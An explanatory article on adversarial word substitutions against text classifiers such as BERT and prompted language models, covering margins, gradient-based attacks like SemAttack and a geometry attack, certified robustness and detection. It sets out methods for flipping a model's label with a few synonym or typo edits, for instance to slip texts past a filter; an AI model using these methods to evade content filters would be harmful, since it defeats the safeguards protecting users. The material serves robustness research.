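# Adversarial token substitutions as a probe of language models' decision boundaries

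## How a language model labels a text and what an adversarial example is

Text classification means assigning a text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as marking an email as spam or giving a review a star rating. Language models, neural networks that learn from large collections of text, do this accurately. But replacing a single word with a near-synonym sometimes changes a model's prediction, even though a human reader would put both versions in the same category. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example, and a procedure that searches for such texts an attack.

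The idea of adversarial examples is older than language models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces it to work on spam filters in 2004 and to two groups that independently found an effective way to fool neural networks in 2013. Much of the early work concerned images, where an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. Words can't be shifted slightly in this way, because each word is either replaced or left alone. Researchers study adversarial examples partly for security, since people have reasons to slip texts past a filter, and partly to learn about the model, since each example marks a place where the model's decision boundary differs from a human reader's.

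Three tasks recur in this research. In the first, a model reads a Yelp review and predicts how many stars, from one to five, the reviewer gave. In the second, it labels a news item from the AG News dataset by topic: World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. Both benchmarks come from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015). In the third, the model reads a pair of sentences from the SNLI corpus and predicts whether the second (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, which contains 570,152 sentence pairs.

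### From a review to a label

*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) includes a one-star Yelp review of a restaurant in Las Vegas. The reviewer writes "Don't choose this place", prefers the hash browns at McDonald's, complains of missing items and, in the last sentence, calls the place an all-round "disappointment". A version of BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) labelled the review. BERT is now a historical model, but its workings are simple enough to follow from end to end.

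A tokenizer first splits the review into tokens, the units of text that a model reads. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens. The tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rare words and misspellings into several tokens. It also adds a special token to the front of every text. This token has no meaning of its own, but the model later uses it to represent the whole text.

The model then converts each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the token. In the version of BERT that Wang and colleagues used, the vector has 768 entries. The model looks up the vector in the embedding matrix, a table with one column for each token in the vocabulary, so "disappointment" and "sorrow" have different columns. BERT adds a second vector for the token's position in the text and a third that marks which sentence of a pair it belongs to, as a task like SNLI requires.

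The vectors now pass through 12 layers. In each layer the vector of every token takes in information from the vectors of all the others, to its left and to its right, so that by the end the vector for "choose" can reflect the "Don't" in front of it. Classification uses only the final vector of the marker at the front. Call it C. For a task with K labels, the output layer holds K rows of weights, each as long as C, and the score of label k is the product of its row with C:

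zₖ = wₖ · C

Five star ratings give five scores, which the literature calls logits. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the scores for one to five stars were 4.0, 2.0, 0.5, −1.0 and −1.5. Softmax would give one star about 85%, two stars 12%, three stars 3% and the rest under 1% each. A higher score always means a higher probability, so the model predicts the label with the highest score. To change the prediction, an attack has to eliminate the margin, which is that label's lead in score over the runner-up.

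The attack by Wang and colleagues replaced "disappointment" with "sorrow". This changed the input vector for that token from one column of the embedding matrix to another and left the other tokens unchanged. But the layers mix information from each token into all the others, so the change affected C and therefore all five scores. The prediction went from one star to five. Replacing "better" with "delicious" in the same review's remark about the hash browns, as a separate edit, had the same effect.

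### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models

BERT first learns from unlabelled text by predicting hidden words. To turn it into a classifier, for star ratings for example, someone adds an output layer with K rows of weights, one for each label, and continues training on labelled examples. This second stage, called fine-tuning, adjusts the new rows and all of BERT's 110 million existing parameters together. The resulting network does one task, and its list of labels is built into the output layer.

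A large language model can label a text without being trained for that task. The user writes a prompt that names the possible labels, includes the text and asks for an answer. Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, distinguish zero-shot prompts, which contain only the instructions, from few-shot prompts, which add some texts with their correct labels. Neither kind changes the model's weights. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next token. The user can get a label by letting the model write its answer and reading the label from the words, or by comparing the probabilities of the tokens that name the labels. The earlier studies that Proboszcz and Cichosz reviewed all used the first method. The paper's own experiments favour the second wherever one wants a probability and not just a label.

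The second route also produces something close to BERT's five scores, so we can still define a margin. Unlike a fine-tuned classifier, a prompted model also receives instructions as tokens, and rewording them can shift the scores even if the review is unchanged.

Fine-tuned classifiers, the kind that the older attack papers studied, still have a place alongside prompted models for simple, high-volume sorting, even if BERT itself is dated. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared BERT and two close relatives with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded. On AG News, BERT scored 94.4 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights all labels equally, and the best prompted model scored 91.4. On IMDB film reviews, the best prompted model scored 96.5 and the best fine-tuned model scored 94.8. A million AG News requests cost between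 $6 and $10 with the fine-tuned models and between $276 and $1,272 with the prompted ones.

### Gradients, and who can compute them

An attacker who wants to change a label needs to know which edits push the scores in the right direction. Trying them all is slow. For a review of 135 tokens, with 30,000 possible replacements for each, testing every one-token substitution would take about four million runs of the model, and testing every pair of substitutions would take far more.

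The gradient offers a shortcut. Embeddings are vectors of ordinary numbers, so one can ask what happens to a score when one of those numbers moves slightly. The gradient of a score with respect to an embedding is the list of answers, one rate of change for each of the 768 entries. If the first entry of the gradient is −2, raising the first number in the embedding by 0.01 lowers the score by about 0.02. For a small movement δ of the whole embedding e, with gradient g,

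score(e + δ) ≈ score(e) + g · δ

One forward and one backward pass through the model's layers give the gradient for every token in the text. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the model's weights, but an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the text's embeddings instead.

The gradient approximation holds only near the starting point, which matters more for text than for images. Brightening a pixel slightly still gives a valid image, but a slightly shifted embedding of "disappointment" is generally not the embedding of any word. The nearest real word may be so far away that the gradient predicts its effect badly. Every attack that uses gradients on text has to deal with this gap, and SemAttack does so by moving embeddings freely and then mapping them back to actual words.

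Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. Wang and colleagues call access white-box when the attacker has the model's parameters and gradients, and black-box when the attacker sees only the confidence of its outputs. NIST's white-box attacker also knows the training data, and NIST places partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the parameters, in a gray zone between the two. It also divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, where a query returns confidence scores or logits, and decision-based attacks, where it returns only the final label.

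This distinction matters in practice for large language models. Anyone can compute gradients for a model with downloadable weights. According to Valdes Gonzalez, commercial models that can be reached only through a provider's interface typically return either an answer alone or a stand-in for likelihood that varies by provider. An outside researcher may then see that an edit flipped a label, but not how close the label was to flipping beforehand. White-box results are more informative for studying a model and also show the worst case, but they do not measure how easily an outsider could find the same edits.

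### Two conditions for an adversarial example

An edited text counts as an adversarial example only if the edit changes the model's prediction without changing the correct label. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives a counterexample: changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" reverses the sentiment, so the model should change its label. The definition also assumes that the model labelled the original text correctly, so that the edit turns a correct prediction into an error.

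SemAttack gives a standard example of an adversarial substitution. A Yelp reviewer complains that a business needs to hire "experienced sales rep" who are mature enough for the job. BERT correctly gave the sentence the most negative of five ratings, but gave it the most positive when "experienced" was changed to "skilled". The change almost certainly left the correct label the same, because the complaint is the same and no reader would take the second version for a five-star review.

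Some edits meet the conditions without replacing one real word with another. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked an older kind of network that read text letter by letter, and changed "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about the South African township of Soweto. The network's prediction changed from World, with 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, with 95% confidence. A reader sees a typo and still knows what the item is about.

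The second condition concerns the label, not the meaning, and one can change without the other. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a classifier that sorts passages into modern and early modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The meaning can also change while the correct label stays the same. In one SNLI example that Wang and colleagues attacked, the premise describes people on a street, one of them holding a sign with arrows, and the hypothesis is that the people are walking down the street. The attack changed the arrows to swords, and the model's label went from entailment to contradiction, even though what is on the sign has no bearing on whether anyone is walking.

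The correct label depends on the task, which makes the second condition harder to check than the first. On Yelp, it is the reviewer's rating, and nobody can ask the reviewer to rate the edited version. For a tenth of SNLI, Bowman and colleagues collected five judgements per pair and took the label that at least three people chose. At least three people agreed on 98% of these pairs, but all five agreed on only 58%. A claim that an edit did not change the correct label is weaker the more people disagree about the original text.

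### Measuring an attack

The success rate is the share of attacked texts that end with a wrong label. Any wrong label counts in an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack succeeds only if it produces the wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. Wang and colleagues used targeted attacks that pushed reviews with one or two stars towards five and all others towards one, so their printed examples go from one end of the scale to the other.

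The perturbation rate is the share of words in a text that the attack changed. It should be reported with the success rate, because an attack that can rewrite half a review will nearly always succeed. Against BERT on Yelp, the strongest version of SemAttack had an untargeted success rate of 97.6% with 4.3% of words changed, and a targeted success rate of 93.8% with 10.2% changed. The reviews averaged 135 words, so the attack changed roughly six words in the untargeted case and fourteen in the targeted one. The flip from "experienced" to "skilled" is therefore an easier case than the typical one. On SNLI, where the attack could edit only the hypothesis, the untargeted success rate was 92.6% with 15.6% of words changed. Hypotheses averaged only seven words, so the attack usually needed to change about one.

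Success rates also depend on which texts are counted. Morris and colleagues start from texts that the model labels correctly, and they distinguish the success rate from after-attack accuracy, the model's accuracy once all successful edits are in place. Wang and colleagues define the untargeted success rate as the share of edited texts whose predicted label differs from the true one. They report that BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 70.6% to 2.4% under attack. That 2.4% and the 97.6% success rate add up to 100%, so both figures appear to describe the same set of texts, but the formula doesn't specify whether that set included reviews that BERT had already mislabeled. If it did, an attack that changed nothing would have had a success rate of 29.4%.

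## The decision boundary and how far a text is from it

To follow the margin through an attack, fix the original label and write the margin of an input x as

m(x) = s(x) − r(x)

where s is the score of the original label and r is the highest score of any other label. In the earlier example of a one-star review the margin was 2, which makes the top label exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable as the runner-up. The prediction stays the same while m is positive and has changed once m is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs with m = 0, where two labels tie for the top score.

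### From a margin to a distance

A margin is a difference between scores, so it doesn't show how far an input would have to move to reach the boundary. That also depends on how fast the margin falls along the way. Let g be the gradient of m at x. As with a single score, a small movement δ changes the margin by about g · δ, so it reaches the boundary when g · δ = −m(x). Many movements satisfy this equation, and the shortest one runs directly against the gradient, because any sideways component adds length without changing the margin. Each unit of movement in that direction lowers m by ‖g‖, the length of the gradient. The distance to the boundary is therefore approximately

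|m(x)| / ‖g‖

Suppose an input has only two numbers, a and b, and its margin is m = 3a + 4b − 5. At the point (2, 1) the margin is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. The gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the boundary is 5/5 = 1 unit away. Moving one unit against the gradient means adding (−0.6, −0.8), which leads to (1.4, 0.2). The margin there is 4.2 + 0.8 − 5 = 0, so this point is on the boundary.

Doubling every score raises both the margin at (2, 1) and the gradient's length to 10, so the distance is still 1. The second model's confidence is much higher, but its boundary is in the same place. Confidence alone is therefore a poor measure of how close an input is to a flip.

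The formula is exact in this example because m is linear. In a neural network the gradient changes from point to point, so a single step usually lands short of the boundary or beyond it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, therefore repeat the step. Their algorithm, designed for images, computes the margin and gradient, moves by the amount the formula gives, and repeats this from each new point until the label changes. Because the steps tend to converge on the boundary itself, the algorithm finally lengthens the whole movement by 2% to cross it.

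With more than two labels, DeepFool applies the formula to each rival label separately and moves the input toward the nearest boundary, which may not be the one for the label with the second-highest score. For example, a label that trails by 2 points is 2 units away if the gap closes at 1 point per unit, while a label that trails by 3 points is only 1 unit away if its gap closes at 3 points per unit.

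Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest change that crosses the boundary. It still found much smaller changes than a cruder method that takes one step of fixed size. On the image classifier GoogLeNet, DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19% of the length of the image vector, while the one-step method needed changes of 4.7% to fool nine images in ten. The one-step method alone would therefore have greatly overestimated how far the images were from the boundary.

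### Most points in embedding space are not texts

For a text, x is the list of its token embeddings. BERT represents each token with 768 numbers, so a 135-token review is a point in a space of 103,680 dimensions. The margin has a value at every point in that space, and the boundary is a continuous surface within it. Actual texts occupy only scattered points, so the nearest point on the boundary is almost never a text.

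In the two-number example, suppose that the input at (2, 1) is a word whose only permitted replacements lie at (1, 1) and (2, −0.5). The first is 1 unit away, the same distance as the boundary, but its margin is 2, so the label stays the same. The second is 1.5 units away and has a margin of −1, so it flips the label. The nearest word across the boundary is therefore farther away than the boundary itself, and with a different vocabulary there might be no word across it.

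Distance from the boundary can therefore mean either the length of a movement in a continuous space, which the formula estimates, or the number of words that have to be changed. SemAttack gets from the first to the second by token projection, the subject of the next section. An alternative is to use the boundary only to guide the search and to move between real texts throughout.

### The geometry attack

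Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) took this second route in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. Their attack treats a classifier as an encoder, which turns the whole text into one fixed-size vector, followed by a final network, which turns that vector into scores. Each round of the attack has four steps.

1. Find the most salient word. The attack replaces each word in turn with an unknown-word token and records how much the probability of the correct label drops. It picks the word with the largest drop.
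2. Run DeepFool on the final network to find the boundary point nearest to the current text vector. The line from the text vector to that point gives the direction to aim for.
3. Try every synonym of the chosen word that the dictionary database WordNet lists. For each one, encode the edited text and measure how far its vector has moved in the chosen direction. Keep the synonym that moves it furthest, or keep the original word if every synonym moves it backwards.
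4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, set that word aside and begin again with the next.

Step 3 doesn't count movement parallel to the boundary, because it brings the text no closer to crossing. In the two-number example, the shortest path to the boundary runs in the direction (−0.6, −0.8). The replacement at (1, 1) moves the input 0.6 units in that direction, and the one at (2, −0.5) moves it 1.2 units. The boundary is 1 unit away, so only the second replacement crosses it.

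Meng and Wattenhofer report the distances for several texts, including a negative review of the film *Planet of the Dinosaurs* that a recurrent network (an LSTM) labelled correctly with 84% confidence. Replacing "boredom" with "ennui" reduced the distance to the boundary from 0.80 to 0.56. Then replacing "save" with "preserve" reduced it to 0.25, and finally replacing "unfortunately" with "regrettably" took it to −0.14, so the text had crossed the boundary and was now classified as positive. In another negative review, which the model labelled with 99% confidence, replacing "tedious" with "wordy" was enough to take the distance from 2.45 to −1.89. The second review started about three times as far from the boundary as the first, so a text that is farther away in the continuous space can need fewer word changes to cross.

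The distance of −1.89 is probably a misprint for −0.19. With two labels, the margin equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so we can calculate it from the printed confidences. Dividing the margin by the printed distance should give the length of the gradient, which hardly varies if the final network is close to linear. The result is between 2.0 and 2.1 for the starting point of 2.45 and the other four distances in the dinosaur review, but 0.2 for −1.89. The prediction did flip, but the model still gave the correct label a probability of 40% after the change, which fits a text just over the boundary.

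These distances are measured in the space of text vectors, which the encoder outputs and the final network takes as input, not in word-embedding space. They cannot be compared with distances from another model, because its encoder may stretch the space differently.

On IMDB film reviews, the attack flipped 99.1% of the LSTM's correct labels and 96.1% of a convolutional network's, replacing on average 3.0% and 3.2% of the words. On AG News, the success rates for the same two models were 87.1% and 86.5%, with 14.9% and 16.3% of the words replaced. The reviews averaged 258 words and the news items 43, so a typical attack changed about eight words in a review and six or seven in a news item. The printed examples are easier than average, since they needed only one to three changes.

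Some of the news flips may not have been errors. Crowd workers correctly labeled 90% of the original news items in a sample but only 81% of the altered ones. For film reviews the figures were 92% and 90%. The networks are also dated, and Meng and Wattenhofer left models such as BERT, whose token vectors depend on context, for later work. A follow-up, *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021), applied the same geometric idea to pretrained representations to generate training examples.

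### What a search can establish

If the candidate substitutes for each word are fixed, a successful attack with k substitutions shows that the smallest number needed to flip the text's classification is at most k. A better search may find a smaller number, so the attack establishes the exact minimum only when k is 1. One-word flips are common in some settings. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), most of the successful attacks on three classifiers, including BERT, changed a single word.

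A failed search establishes nothing about the minimum, since the flip may be among the combinations it never tried. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) trained small convolutional networks to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They allowed up to three typos per sentence, each replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. One network was trained on adversarial examples made with HotFlip, the gradient-based attack of Ebrahimi and colleagues, and its accuracy under that attack was still 74.9%. Huang and colleagues then ran the network on every permitted combination of typos, up to 1.4 million for a single sentence, and counted a sentence as correct only if the label stayed correct for all of them. Accuracy fell to 25.8%, so the attack had missed an existing flip for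 about half of the sentences.

The gap was much smaller for synonyms. Up to three substitutions gave at most 5,136 versions of a sentence, and accuracy was 76.8% under HotFlip and 74.6% under exhaustive checking. But HotFlip still missed some very simple flips. In a review that praised a film as the kind of romp that Hollywood "too rarely provides", it did not find that changing "provides" to "gives" turned the prediction from positive to negative. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) reports the same kind of gap for a network that read AG News letter by letter. For one set of permitted edits, its accuracy was 71.5% under HotFlip and 60.1% under exhaustive checking.

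Exhaustive checking gives the exact answer, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of substitutions. Huang and colleagues could not go beyond two typos on AG News. Checking every possible replacement of one word takes far less computation, and a later section describes the results of one such check.

A certificate is a proof that no permitted edit of a given size changes the label. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) require the margin to stay positive for every text within k character insertions, deletions or replacements of the original. A certificate for k edits therefore gives a lower bound of k + 1 on the number of edits needed to change the label.

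One way to get a certificate is to enclose all the permitted texts in a region of embedding space and work out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take within it. If the lowest possible score of the current label is above the highest possible score of every other label, no permitted edit can flip the text. Huang and colleagues needed only two passes through the network for this, however many combinations of edits the region contained. But the region also contains points that are not texts, and the ranges widen from layer to layer. The calculation can therefore fail for a text that no permitted edit would flip, so a failed certificate is inconclusive, as is a failed attack.

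The upper and lower bounds can be far apart. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) studied small two-layer networks that classify IMDB reviews. They allowed an attacker to replace any number of words, each with one of up to eight near neighbours. Attacks reduced accuracy to about 50%. For networks with ordinary training, the layer-by-layer calculation could not certify any reviews, so the true accuracy under the worst permitted edits is between 0% and about 50%. Special training narrows this gap but usually lowers accuracy on unedited text somewhat. It also changes the model, and therefore the boundary one set out to measure.

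### Certificates by majority vote

Following ranges through every layer requires the model's weights and becomes less informative with depth, so it suits large language models poorly. Randomised smoothing requires only the model's answers. It builds a new classifier that makes many randomly altered copies of a text, has the model label each copy and returns the most common label.

The certificate rests on a counting argument. Suppose that a text has n words and that each copy keeps s of them, chosen at random, and blanks out the rest. An attacker who changes d words affects only the copies that keep at least one of those words. The share of such copies is

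Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. All other copies are the same as before, so no label's share of the vote can change by more than Δ. If the leading label is ahead of every other by more than 2Δ, the attacker can't change the outcome.

For example, suppose the text has 20 words, each copy keeps four, and the leading label gets 95% of the votes and its only rival 5%. The lead is 0.90. Δ is 0.20 for one changed word, 0.37 for two and 0.51 for three, and doubling these gives 0.40, 0.74 and 1.02. The first two are below the lead, so changing any one or two words cannot change the winning label. The third is above the lead, so the argument gives no guarantee for three. The certified radius is the largest number of substitutions for which the guarantee holds, here two.

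In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied the method to ChatGPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. They first shortened each text to the words that a language model ranked as most important. Because a copy full of blanks is hard to classify, they filled the gaps with synonyms. They then grouped the copies by meaning and counted votes only from the largest group. They used 1,000 copies of each text and applied a statistical margin of error to the vote shares, which gave the certificate a nominal confidence of 95%. The average certified radius was 1.58 words for SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), 3.51 for AG News and 1.16 for GSM8K (school mathematics problems), compared with 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 for an older method that leaves the blanks in place. The radii varied widely from text to text, and on SST-2 their standard deviation was as large as their mean.

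The certificate covers the majority vote over altered copies and gives no guarantee for a single query with the unaltered text, so these numbers do not measure how far a text is from ChatGPT-3.5's own decision boundary. The radius also counts edits to the shortened text, not the full one. If a substitution changes which words the ranking step keeps, one edit to the full text can become several edits to the shortened text.

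The proof also has gaps. CluCERT multiplies Δ by a factor γ between 0 and 1, because a copy that keeps a changed word doesn't always change its label. A smaller γ gives a larger radius, so the guarantee holds only if γ is at least as large as its worst value over all possible attacks. The appendix to *CluCERT* (2025) defines γ this way but then substitutes an estimate, the leading label's share of the vote on the original text, by assuming that two events are roughly independent. The argument also requires that copies which keep none of the changed words be identical before and after the attack. This is true when the words not kept are replaced with blanks, but it can fail when they are replaced with synonyms, because the synonyms of the attacker's word can differ from those of the original. The radii are best read as estimates that would be lower bounds if these assumptions held.

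### How far past the boundary the found examples lie

An attack usually stops as soon as the label changes, so one might expect the altered text to lie just past the boundary, where a small repair would restore the old label. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to detect adversarial texts. A second language model, trained to spot replaced words, finds the five most suspicious tokens in a text. The detector masks these tokens, has the classifier label the text again, and flags the text if confidence in the current label has moved by more than about 0.3.

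In tests with four attacks on BERT classifiers for three datasets, the detector caught at least 96% of the adversarial texts in every combination, at a setting that falsely flagged 10% of normal texts. In one news item about an email scam, the attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and BERT's label changed from Science/Technology with 97% confidence to World with 54%. After masking, the label returned to Science/Technology with 96% confidence.

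None of this measures distance, though. Zhu and colleagues hypothesize closeness to the boundary, and their detection score measures only how much confidence in the current label changes, whether or not the original label returns. Masking also differs from restoring the original words. In the scam example, the masks covered an instance of "chief" that the attack had not changed. In a report on an Olympic cycling race, the original label returned although several altered words remained, including "decorating" in place of "medal".

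Restoring the original words would also be weak evidence of how far a text is from the boundary. If an attack substitutes one word at a time and stops as soon as the label changes, undoing the last substitution must bring back the old label, because the text had that label one step earlier. This is true no matter how far the last substitution moved the text.

The last substitution can move a text far past the boundary. In a news item that Meng and Wattenhofer attacked, replacing "killer" with "slayer" changed the label from World to Sports and the distance from 1.59 to −1.60, leaving the text about as far from the boundary as before, but on the other side. The probability of the correct label fell from 98% to under 2%. The dinosaur review, however, ended just past the boundary, at −0.14. Where a text ends up depends on how much the available words change the distance, and on whether the attack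 stops when the label first changes or, like SemAttack, can target a set margin beyond the boundary.

Texts that are almost on the decision boundary can change label without being edited. For *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and ran each on the same texts under different technical conditions, such as lower numerical precision. Rounding differences changed a label only when the top two labels were almost tied. By that standard, even the scam item, with 54% for the wrong label, was probably some way past the boundary.

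## SemAttack: searching in embedding space and returning to words

SemAttack uses gradients to move a text's embeddings freely through continuous space, whereas the geometry attack moves from one real text to another. After each step, token projection replaces every moved embedding with the nearest embedding of a permitted token, so the model always labels an actual text. To help the edited texts read naturally, Wang and colleagues limited each token's replacements to a short list, its candidate set, instead of allowing BERT's whole vocabulary.

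### The three candidate sets

The attack can draw candidates from three sources, separately or together. The candidates normally include the original word, so the attack can leave a token unchanged.

Typos are the simplest source of substitutions. For "good", the SemAttack preprint lists "gopd", "god" and "6ood", but the published version lists only "god". This difference matters because BERT's tokenizer usually splits a misspelling like "gopd" into several tokens, while token projection replaces one token with one other token. In all the typo attacks that Wang and colleagues print, the replacement is itself a word. For example, in a review that says "Mercedes does the best mani and pedi!", changing "best" to "bet" lowered the predicted rating from five stars to one.

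The attack takes synonyms from WordNet and leaves out broader terms, which can give odd substitutes such as "rank" for "fifth". Of a word's synonyms, it keeps only those with the most frequent part of speech. The synonyms don't depend on the sentence, however, and they come in their basic form. In one review, "reached out to me" became "achieve out to me", which changed the prediction from one star to five.

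The third set, contextual neighbours, does depend on the sentence. Wang and colleagues built it in four steps.

1. They took 22,271 common English words and, for each one, up to 100 Wikipedia sentences that contain it.
2. They ran BERT on these sentences and stored the vector that it produced for the word in each sentence. This gave 2,181,622 vectors, or about 98 per word.
3. To find candidates for a token in a review, they run BERT on the review and look up the 700 stored vectors closest to the token's own.
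4. They count how many of the 700 belong to each word and keep the words that appear more than 8 times.

The last step removes words that come close only in an unusual sentence. It also separates the senses of a word. The neighbours of "experienced" include "skilled" and "trained" when it describes a sales rep, and "encountered" and "saw" when it appears in "what I've experienced here".

The table gives the published lists for "good" in a hotel review and for "ordered" in two other reviews, without the original word.

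| Token | Typos | WordNet synonyms | Contextual neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" (a hotel) | god | estimable, adept, full, effective, dear, beneficial, dependable | spacious, marvelous, marvel, wonderful |
| "ordered" (food) | none | rate, ordain, arrange, order, regulate | ate, tasted |
| "ordered" (a drink) | none | rate, ordain, arrange, order, regulate | ate, drank |

The average set has 5.03 typos, 2.38 synonyms and 4.46 contextual neighbours, or 11.87 candidates in total. The typo figure fits the longer lists in the preprint better than the published lists, so the search may be able to use fewer typos than this.

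Contextual neighbours are words that occur in similar sentences, so they are not necessarily synonyms. The neighbours of "stay" in the hotel review include "internship" and "enroll", and those of "keyboard" (the instrument) include "drummer" and "violin". The procedure doesn't check whether a replacement preserves the correct label. A later section covers how often replacements do.

### The loss

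The search looks for a set of movements e*, one vector for each token, that makes this quantity small:

L(e*) = ‖e*‖ + c · g(x′)

The first term is the overall length of the movements. The second depends on the edited text x′ and measures how far the attack is from its goal. The constant c sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used a loss of this form to attack image classifiers, where an attacker can use the moved input directly.

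In an untargeted attack, g is the margin m of the correct label, with a floor:

g(x′) = max( m(x′), −κ )

In a targeted attack, g is the target label's deficit:

g(x′) = max( r(x′) − s(x′), −κ )

Here s is the score of the target label and r is the highest score of any other label. The earlier review had scores of 4.0, 2.0, 0.5, −1.0 and −1.5 for one to five stars. An untargeted attack on it starts with g = 4.0 − 2.0 = 2. An attack that aims for five stars starts with g = 4.0 + 1.5 = 5.5, so it has a much larger gap to close.

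The constant κ is the required margin. With κ = 0, g stops falling as soon as the label changes. With κ = 1, the value used for Yelp, g falls until the winning label leads by one point, which makes it about 2.7 times as probable as the label it has to beat. After that, only ‖e*‖ can still be reduced, and reducing it moves the embeddings back towards their original positions.

### One round of the search

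The attack starts with all movements at zero, so the first version of x′ is the original text. Each round then does the following.

1. Compute the loss for the current movements and the current text.
2. Change the movements by a small step against the gradient of the loss: e* ← e* − α∇L(e*). A standard optimiser called Adam adjusts the step size α.
3. Add the movements to the original embeddings: e′ = e + e*.
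4. For each token, pick the candidate whose embedding is nearest to the moved embedding. The chosen tokens form the new text x′, which goes into the next round.

The movements accumulate across rounds, even when step 4 returns the original word. A token can therefore drift for several rounds without changing the text, until it is closer to another candidate than to its starting point. This happens once it has moved more than half the distance in the candidate's direction. A single gradient covers the whole text, so every token can drift at once, but most never move far enough to change.

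Step 4 measures distances between columns of the embedding matrix, which are the same in every sentence. But contextual neighbours are close in the space of vectors that BERT computes from the whole sentence. A word can be close to the original in one space and far from it in the other, so the search may not easily reach every word in the candidate set.

Wang and colleagues set the limit at 100 rounds. The printed algorithm always runs all 100 and returns the last text, even if an earlier text flipped the label and the last one did not. But the paper also puts the number of queries below 100, which suggests that the attack can stop early, though the paper gives no rule for when it should.

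### A worked example

The two-number example from the previous section shows how projection can undo a push. The margin is m = 3a + 4b − 5, and the original token is at (2, 1), where m = 5. The boundary is 1 unit away in the direction (−0.6, −0.8). Suppose the token has two candidates, A at (1.6, 1.1) and B at (0.5, 0.6).

A push of length 1 towards the boundary lands exactly on it, at (1.4, 0.2). This point is 0.92 units from A, 0.98 from B and 1 from the original token, so it projects to A. The margin at A is 4.8 + 4.4 − 5 = 4.2, so the label stays the same. A is still 4.2/5 = 0.84 units from the boundary.

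A push of length 1.5 lands at (1.1, −0.2). That point is now 1 unit from B and 1.39 from A, so it projects to B. The margin at B is 1.5 + 2.4 − 5 = −1.1, so the label flips.

A short formula describes what happens for every length of push. Let u be the direction of the push, t its length and d the step from the original token to a candidate. The squared distance from the pushed point to the candidate is

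t² − 2t(u · d) + ‖d‖²

The term t² is the same for all candidates, so projection picks the one with the smallest value of ‖d‖² − 2t(u · d). This value is 0 for the original token, 0.17 − 0.32t for A and 2.41 − 2.44t for B. Projection therefore returns the original token up to a push of about 0.53, A between 0.53 and 1.06, and B beyond that.

When the push is short, ‖d‖² dominates and projection favours a nearby word, but as the push gets longer, u · d dominates and projection favours the word furthest in the direction of the push. If the margin is linear, this word also has the lowest margin, so a long enough push always leads to a word that flips the prediction if any candidate does. This guarantee doesn't hold in a neural network because the direction changes along the way.

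The example also shows that ‖e*‖ is a poor estimate of a text's distance from the boundary. The boundary was 1 unit away, the successful push measured 1.5, and the word that flipped the label was 1.55 units from the original.

### How the gradient gets past the substitution

Step 2 of the search needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the movements. But g depends on the movements only through the choice of words, and a tiny movement usually changes no word. In the example, the margin stays at 4.2 for every push between 0.53 and 1.06 and then drops at once to −1.1. The exact derivative of g is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't exist at the jumps. A search that used this derivative would get no guidance from the model, and the length term would keep the movements at zero.

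The attack must therefore use a substitute for the exact derivative. It could compute the gradient at the embeddings of the substituted words and apply it to the movements as if projection had not happened, or compute the gradient at the moved embeddings before projection. Both give the same gradient in the linear example, where it is (3, 4) everywhere, but in BERT the two gradients can point in different directions. Neither the paper nor the instructions accompanying the official code specifies which substitute SemAttack uses, so anyone who rebuilds the attack from the paper alone has to choose.

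*T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019), an earlier attack with the same first author, deals with this problem explicitly. It writes a whole sentence and adds it to a review or a passage. Picking the highest-scoring word gives no gradient, so during the search T3 uses a softmax over the word scores, each divided by a "temperature" that falls over time. For two words with scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 73% and 27%, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the leading word more than 99.99%. The mixture therefore gets close to a single word but still responds smoothly to small movements.

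The missing detail affects the explanation of how SemAttack finds its edits, but it doesn't put the label flips in doubt, because the success rate is calculated from the model's labels for the finished texts.

### Results with full access to the model

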